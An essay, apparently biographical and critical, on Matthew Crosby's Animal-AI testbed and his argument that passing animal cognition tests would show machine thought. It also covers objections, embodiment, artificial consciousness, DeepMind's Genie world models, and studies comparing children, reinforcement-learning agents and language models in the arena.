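Accidental success can mislead in the same way. In the experiment with crows, stones and water, a frustrated bird might drop a stone by chance, see the food come closer and repeat the action. It could learn to associate dropping stones with getting food without knowing anything about water. Crosby thought a bird would show better evidence of thinking if it put its stone in the water the first time it saw two containers, one of sand and one of water, each with food on top. Some researchers argue that associative learning can explain even planning and tool use in animals. That would be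 awkward for Animal-AI because reinforcement learning is closely related to associative learning.

Shanahan, Crosby and two colleagues from the project took up this problem later in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* describes an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube. Moving the food one way brought it out, and moving it the other way dropped it into a trap. After the birds had learned to get the food, the experimenters gave them tubes with the same working parts in different arrangements. A bird that had only learned an association should fail with the new tubes. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials, which the experimenters took as evidence that these birds understood how the tube worked.

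Tests of object permanence need similar care. An animal can learn to search wherever it last saw the food without understanding that the food still exists. In a harder version, the experimenter hides the food in one of three containers and then swaps that container with an empty one while the animal watches, so an animal that searches where it last saw the food will look in the wrong place.

Shanahan and colleagues wanted researchers to train an AI agent on a very different task involving hidden objects, then give it the standard animal test. An agent that needed further training to pass would fail. They considered it unconvincing to train an agent to find food under one type of container and then test it with another type.

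Even this standard leaves room for doubt. Keas, parrots from New Zealand, are good at getting food out of objects they have never seen, but they may simply be picking at cracks and seams like those on natural containers. New experiments can rule out some simple explanations, but nobody may have thought of others yet.

It is also possible that all thinking is association. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), including Crosby, point out that the philosopher David Hume held a view of this kind. If he was right, they write, improving existing reinforcement learning, perhaps just with larger networks and more computing power, might get most of the way to general intelligence. Showing that an agent had learned by association would then be no reason to deny that it was thinking. They thought it was too early to tell. They considered AI still far behind many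 animals, but saw no reason why machines could not have general intelligence.

### Objections and replies

Near the end of his paper, Crosby answers several objections, including the claim that thinking requires language. He agrees that some human thoughts require it, but replies that a machine that could think only about its physical surroundings would still be thinking. This is a good defence of his test, but it doesn't show that a machine must start with the physical world.

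Others might object that the tests leave out too much: they include no social tasks, the agent's body is very simple, and it never has to learn about a new kind of object during a test. Crosby replied that he could not include everything, and that a more complicated body would have made the tasks too hard to be useful. The existing objects can also be combined into things an agent has never seen, such as a ramp made of six walls. But he conceded that if any of the missing abilities are essential to thought, his list of what a successful agent could do is not convincing.

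A deeper objection is that only humans think, so no collection of animal abilities amounts to thought. Crosby answered that he borrowed the designs of the animal experiments without relying on any claim about what animals understand. He added that even Derek Penn and colleagues, who defend a sharp divide between human and animal minds, accept that this divide arose largely through small evolutionary steps. An agent that passed the tests might therefore need only small additions to think as humans do. This reply concedes part of the objection, because an agent that still needs additions to think is not yet a thinking machine.

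Crosby also compared his tests with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. He considered the corpus the best existing alternative. But the program that won its first competition solved about 20% of the hidden problems by trying combinations of 142 transformations compiled by hand. Crosby thought this was very different from how people solve the puzzles, and that such a difference was less likely in an agent that solved Animal-AI. That is hard to accept without further evidence, because Makoviichuk's climbing reward had also built a designer's insight into the winning agent of 2019.

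The last objection is that the approach is modelled too closely on living things. Crosby said this would be fair if he were proposing a test of general intelligence, which one can define abstractly. He argued that thought is different because people will probably recognise it only in systems that interact with their surroundings in ways that look purposeful.

### The assumption about bodies

Much of Crosby's argument rests on the premise that theories of embodied cognition are right to give action, interaction and prediction a central role in thought. He states this premise openly but does not defend it at length. One of these theories is active inference, which holds that living things build models to predict what they will sense, and act to make sense of it.

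His evidence is that every known thinker has a body and acts in the world. That shows how thought arose in animals, but it may be able to arise in other ways. Without the premise, he could still argue for secret and varied tests, and an agent that passed them all would still be impressive. But he would lose his reason for saying that a purely verbal test omits something necessary, and most of his reason for expecting the animal tasks to be the best route to a thinking machine.

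Shanahan and colleagues offer more support for the premise. They argue that to understand the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle", a person has to know what an object is, what it means to fall and how one event causes another. They conclude that language builds on this kind of common sense, because many animals have some grasp of these things without any language. They also suggest that systems trained only on text, such as the language model GPT-3, might never fully match humans in common sense.

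Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, dispute the idea that bodies are special in this way. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in an abstract space such as language. In their view, embodiment seems promising because of particular features of living bodies, which embodied machines do not reproduce. This is a serious challenge to an experiment whose subject is a rolling ball. Crosby thought that an agent could achieve a lot even with such a simple body, because the interactions available to it matter most. In March 2021 he gave a workshop talk, *Minimal Embodiment is all you need but you need it all*, about minds whose minimal embodiment consists of interaction and prediction.

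### Experts and geniuses

Crosby also joined a debate about how to define AI. The computer scientist Pei Wang had defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agreed that this ability is a key sign of intelligence, but thought the definition left out two kinds of intelligent system.

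The first is the "Resilient Expert", which is so well equipped that it rarely lacks anything it needs. A bee can navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and keeping track of its own movements. So it seldom lacks what it needs to find its way, yet its navigation looks intelligent. Wang's condition applies to a system's overall situation and allows for individual easy tasks, so the bee alone does not refute him. Crosby and Shevlin therefore had to ask readers to imagine a system this well equipped for everything it does.

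The second is the "Fragile Genius", for example a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin thought most people were like this, since few could survive without the knowledge and technology of their society. They proposed giving more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can perform.

Their composer example also shows a limit of the animal tests, since a machine could be brilliant at one difficult thing, fail to find food in the arena and still count as intelligent. This is compatible with Crosby's argument that passing all the tests is enough to show thinking, but failing them does not show its absence.

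### Suffering, consciousness and safety

Crosby wrote about the concerns that AI systems might suffer and that people might use AI in places where its lack of common sense makes it dangerous. None of his known publications deals with catastrophic risk from AI or with AI governance, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists nothing by him on either subject.

*Why Artificial Consciousness Matters?* (2019), a short paper for a symposium on conscious AI, deals with the first. It is about phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to have an experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling an emotion. Crosby argued that the first conscious AI would probably be closer to a mouse than to a superintelligence, because most theories of consciousness do not require great intelligence. He cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared the first such systems to human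 infants with cognitive and emotional deficits. Early versions of any technology are crude, so the first conscious systems might have defects that make them suffer.

Crosby then applied three conditions for taking a problem seriously: the harm must be large, it must be reasonably likely, and there must be some way to reduce it. He thought the harm could be very large because developers routinely run many copies of a program, so there would probably be many copies of a conscious one. Better theories of consciousness could reduce the harm by helping developers recognise such systems and avoid creating them. He considered the research urgent, writing that the worst outcome would be to discover too late that people had already been making AI systems that suffer.

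His case is weakest on how likely conscious AI is. He argued that it was too early to rule out creating conscious AI, especially by accident, but this does not show that it is reasonably likely. He also assumed from the start that consciousness depends on physical processes and that materials other than brains could support it.

The paper also proposes using AI to examine theories of consciousness. In what Crosby called the Roomba Test, after the robot vacuum cleaner, a researcher looks for the simplest machine that a theory would count as conscious. If calling that machine conscious seems absurd, the theory's supporters can revise the theory or accept the result. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts are connected, accept that a few linked logic gates are conscious.

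In a second thought experiment, from the philosopher David Chalmers, a conscious agent lives inside a simulation. It searches its world for the source of its thoughts and never finds it, because the program that produces them runs on a computer outside the simulation. The agent correctly concludes that its mind is separate from its world. Crosby did not think this meant people should believe the same about themselves.

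The warning about suffering is somewhat relevant to his own project, Animal-AI. He observed that AI could not yet match simple animals in adapting to unexpected changes or in other behaviour people associate with consciousness, and Animal-AI was meant to help AI catch up. His 2020 paper on thinking machines does not discuss whether an agent that passed the tests could suffer.

The concern about common sense appears in a chapter on AI in the workplace that Cheke, Halina and Crosby wrote for the OECD. They warn that a self-driving car might learn that a child on the pavement could run into the road, but not that a child could run after a ball in the road. They add that a care robot that did not understand objects could injure someone while washing or dressing them. They also mention the algorithm that assigned A-level exam grades to British students. This example is less fitting, because none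 of the skills they discuss, such as object permanence, would have corrected a grading formula. They recommend adapting tests from animal and child psychology to find out which of these skills an AI system has, and adding tests of social understanding, which the Animal-AI testbed lacks.

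## DeepMind, and the later life of the tests, 2021 to 2026

Crosby had joined DeepMind by 24 May 2022, when a psychology journal published Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. Its declaration of interests lists him, Beyret and Shanahan as DeepMind employees. His start date is not public. The Leverhulme Centre's undated staff page, which includes a project that began in 2021, gives his job at DeepMind as Senior Research Scientist and describes his work as "building intelligent agents". He was still at DeepMind in early 2025, according to another paper on Animal-AI, and no more recent description of his job seems to be public. Beyret became a research engineer at DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre's *Benjamin Beyret* page.

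### The Genie credits

Google DeepMind credits a Matt McGill as a key contributor to Genie 3, which it announced on 5 August 2025. *Genie 4*, the page for its successor, lists him as a core contributor. No known source connects this McGill with Crosby, so the identification rests on the name and the employer. It is plausible, but even if it is correct, the credits reveal little about his work because they do not give anyone's specific role.

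Both systems are world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that turns a written description into a scene the user can move through at 24 frames per second. It generates each new frame from the earlier ones, so small mistakes can build up. The scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the system's visual memory goes back up to a minute, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

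Genie 4 added sound and made physics and human movement more realistic. DeepMind announced it on 27 October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). Only selected testers could use it at first, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan began to get access on 18 November, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

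DeepMind wants to use these worlds to train and test agents. People have to build an ordinary simulator's scenes, but a world model could generate as many as an agent needs. Google called this "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation" (Parisi, 2025, *Genie 3 World Model Produces Minutes of Video in Real Time*). The Genie 4 page suggests that agents such as SIMA, which DeepMind built to act in 3D worlds, could learn new skills in generated worlds. In an early robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the simulation.

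Generated worlds are not yet well suited to the kind of test Crosby designed. In the Animal-AI arena, the game engine keeps track of a ball that has rolled behind a wall, so it is still there when the agent looks for it. Google DeepMind lists object permanence among Genie 4's weaknesses, because objects can change over time, particularly in longer sessions or as the user moves around. An agent could therefore search in the right place and find nothing, and researchers could not tell whether the error was in the agent or in the generated world. Genie 4 also supports only about a minute of continuous interaction.

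### Children against the 2019 agents

Meanwhile, work on Animal-AI continued at Cambridge and Valencia. Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist at Cambridge, led much of it alongside Cheke, Halina and Hernández-Orallo. They first needed to check the team's assumption that people could pass nearly all the tests.

For the 2022 study, the researchers turned 40 tasks into a browser game, choosing four at random from each of the testbed's ten levels. The levels range from reaching food in an open arena to using objects as tools. Children aged 6 to 10 watched a two-minute video, practised, and then played with the arrow keys. They had twice as long as the AI agents to finish each task, to allow for their slower reactions.

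Fifty-nine children completed all 40 tasks. The researchers excluded seven who did badly on the four easiest, leaving 52. They applied the same rule to the 2019 competition entries and kept 30. This favoured the AI agents, because it removed many that could barely reach food.

Each score was the percentage of available points won. The children averaged 61% and the agents 34%. The two best agents, Trrrrr and Ironbar, each scored about 49%, better than only 22% of the children. Children and agents did about equally well on the first two levels, which involve reaching food and choosing between visible rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight.

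The children's age made little difference, and experience with joystick-controlled games seemed to matter more. However, the published averages for six- and eight-year-olds are identical, as are those for seven- and ten-year-olds, which looks like a copying error.

At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so all of them are possible for people, but the children's average score was below the average pass mark. They did particularly badly on two tasks that required them to pull food out of a danger zone with a hook, although human infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks and gorilla infants at about 26. The virtual version has no "pull" action, so a player has to turn away from the food to push the handle, or back into the handle. The hook is also too big to see all at once. An agent that fails this test may therefore understand less about tools than an infant does,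 or it may just be struggling with the arena.

Some of the agents' mistakes are easier to interpret. Both top agents ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. They also did worse on a simple navigation task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours. Trrrrr could reach food inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was outside. An agent that understood how to get around obstacles should have been able to handle these changes.

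The delayed gratification tasks show why Crosby wanted several tests of each ability. Ironbar waited for the extra food in one task but failed another in which the lights went out, while Trrrrr did the reverse. A researcher using only one task would have credited one agent with self-control and the other with none. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suspected that neither agent had the ability and that details of each task explained the successes.

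The comparison has other limits. The children played at home without supervision, so a parent or older sibling could have helped. Unlike the agents, they could also learn from one task to the next. But the agents received their speed directly as numbers, which may explain why the top two beat the average child on some of the tasks in the dark. The study also covers only entrants to one competition in 2019, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning could achieve in general.

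Crosby contributed to the original idea, provided resources and materials, and reviewed the paper. Voudouris collected the data, analysed it with Cheke and wrote the text.

Part of the study's funding came from RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence), a project on measuring the abilities of AI systems. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the project from 2021 to 2023. Crosby's staff page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the project but not his role in it.

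### The third version

The same grant helped fund the third version of the arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe it in *The Animal-AI Environment* (*Behavior Research Methods*, 2025; preprint 2023), which has the same main title as the 2019 paper. The new version runs faster and has buttons, food dispensers, and food that becomes more or less valuable over time. Researchers can also automatically generate many variations of a task, which makes it easier to check whether an agent is relying on something irrelevant, such as colour. By then the project's library included more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone.

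Crosby contributed to the concept, analysis, software and editing. He did this work before joining DeepMind, according to the paper's declaration of interests. He had also co-written two papers on agents for the arena, one in 2021 on exploring out of curiosity and one in 2022 on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tried two general-purpose learning algorithms in the new version. One was PPO, which the top two entrants of 2019 had customised. The other was Dreamer-v3, which builds an internal model of its world and uses it to choose actions. Dreamer-v3 had achieved the best results of its time in the video game Minecraft.

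One experiment copied the boxes in which psychologists teach rats to press a lever for food. The agent had to press a button and then collect the food that appeared. Dreamer-v3 learned to do this, and did better when training began with the agent right in front of the button and gradually moved it further away. PPO did no better than an agent acting at random, even with the same gradual training.

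The researchers then trained both algorithms on the testbed itself. Each practised for 25 million steps, starting with the easiest level and adding the others one at a time, until it had seen one version of all 300 tasks. It then faced all 900 configurations. The table shows where each agent would have finished in the 2019 competition, and its odds of passing a test compared with those of the random agent. (Odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.)

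| Player | Place out of 64 | Odds relative to random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6–10, on 40 tasks | not ranked | 47.2 |
| Trrrrr | 1 | 22.1 |
| Ironbar | 2 | 21.9 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 | 6.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 27 | 6.2 |
| Random agent | 60 | 1 |
| PPO | 61 | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives 19 for the two winners, but its table of results gives the figures above. PPO's result was not significantly different from the random agent's.)

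The 2019 winners had never seen the tests, yet they easily beat two agents that had practised on them. Trrrrr beat the standard PPO agent even though both used versions of the same algorithm. Trrrrr had more practice, at 70 million steps, but Ironbar had only 20 million. The entrants' careful preparation therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, which supports the 2019 warning that a score reflects an agent's training as well as its algorithm. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues expected more training and a better sequence of practice tasks to improve their results.

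The two agents failed to exploit tests they had seen, but a larger system or one with more practice might do better, so these results don't settle whether Crosby needed to keep the tests secret. Neither the second Olympics nor the new set of hidden tasks seems to have appeared.

The project had also become more useful to people who study animals. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina propose using computer models to test explanations of animal behaviour, and present Animal-AI as a shared environment for doing so. In a survey they cite, 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers already used such models. One study they describe gave a learning algorithm the same inputs and actions as cockatoos opening a puzzle box, then compared how the algorithm and the birds learned. They admit that such a model leaves a lot out. For example, a bird has to use its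 beak and claws skilfully to remove a metal disc, but the model represents this as a yes-or-no variable. The Animal-AI arena simulates more of the physical problem, though its agent is a rolling ball without a beak or claws to handle objects.

### Language models in the arena

In 2020, Crosby argued that a focus on language had led AI research in the wrong direction. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models that can take images as input in his arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Voudouris and Cheke were co-authors, but Crosby was not.

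The models played the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each. At each turn, a model received an image of the arena and replied with a short script, in which it could write down its reasoning, move a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. The instructions described the objects and gave advice about distances, but the models had no practice in the arena.

All three models passed some tests on the first two levels. On later levels they passed only an occasional test, and on the hardest their success rates were close to zero. They never did better than the top ten competition agents, and the children were clearly ahead on most levels. The models matched the agents on four levels, but hardly anyone passed those tests, so the scores are weak evidence of which group was more capable.

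The researchers also gave the models a worked example with images, to match the children's video, and repeated the first three levels. The example made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on two of the levels, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude improved on one and got worse on another.

The controls put the models at a serious disadvantage. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so if it turned halfway round it could miss food to its right. Models often lined up almost correctly, rolled past the food and had to turn back. They could use only 30 scripts per task, while the children and competition agents could change direction at every step. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledged that steering might have been harder than the reasoning on some tests. The tasks had been public for years, so some models may have seen them in training, but that should have raised their scores.

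Other tests avoid the steering problem by asking questions about pictures or videos. Mecattaf and colleagues describe one in which models had to judge whether a tower of blocks would stay up, and only GPT-4V did better than chance. Another used videos in which objects sometimes changed shape or vanished when something passed in front of them, and models did no better than chance at judging whether the events were physically plausible. So awkward controls don't fully explain the weak results of that period.

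These models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a later run of language models in the arena. Researchers are still studying the problem, though. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) reports a negative result. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models that handle images and text with children on cognitive tasks, and *TriPhysBench* (2026) tests the physical intelligence of agents with bodies. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) is relevant to Crosby's emphasis on interaction.

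### Was Crosby right about language?

The case against Crosby's view is that systems trained mainly on language have advanced much further than it suggested. They can write software and solve difficult mathematical problems without first learning to find food in a simulated arena. The language models did poorly in that arena, but they passed some of the easier tests with only written instructions and a camera image, which is impressive because the best agents of 2019 had needed tens of millions of practice steps.

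On the other hand, the models were weak roughly where Crosby would have expected. They could discuss physical objects fluently but were much worse than children at dealing with them. DeepMind's plan to train agents in simulated worlds is also close to his idea that a machine should learn by acting and predicting.

Later developments have counted against his broad claim about the direction of research. Language turned out to be a very productive route, and even Genie 4, which generates worlds for agents to act in, relies on Gemini models to keep its scenes coherent. A narrower claim is better supported, that skill with words does not guarantee an understanding of the physical world and researchers therefore need to test for it separately. The arena results support this only for the models of 2024. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with better controls to find out how far the latest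 models have caught up with the children.
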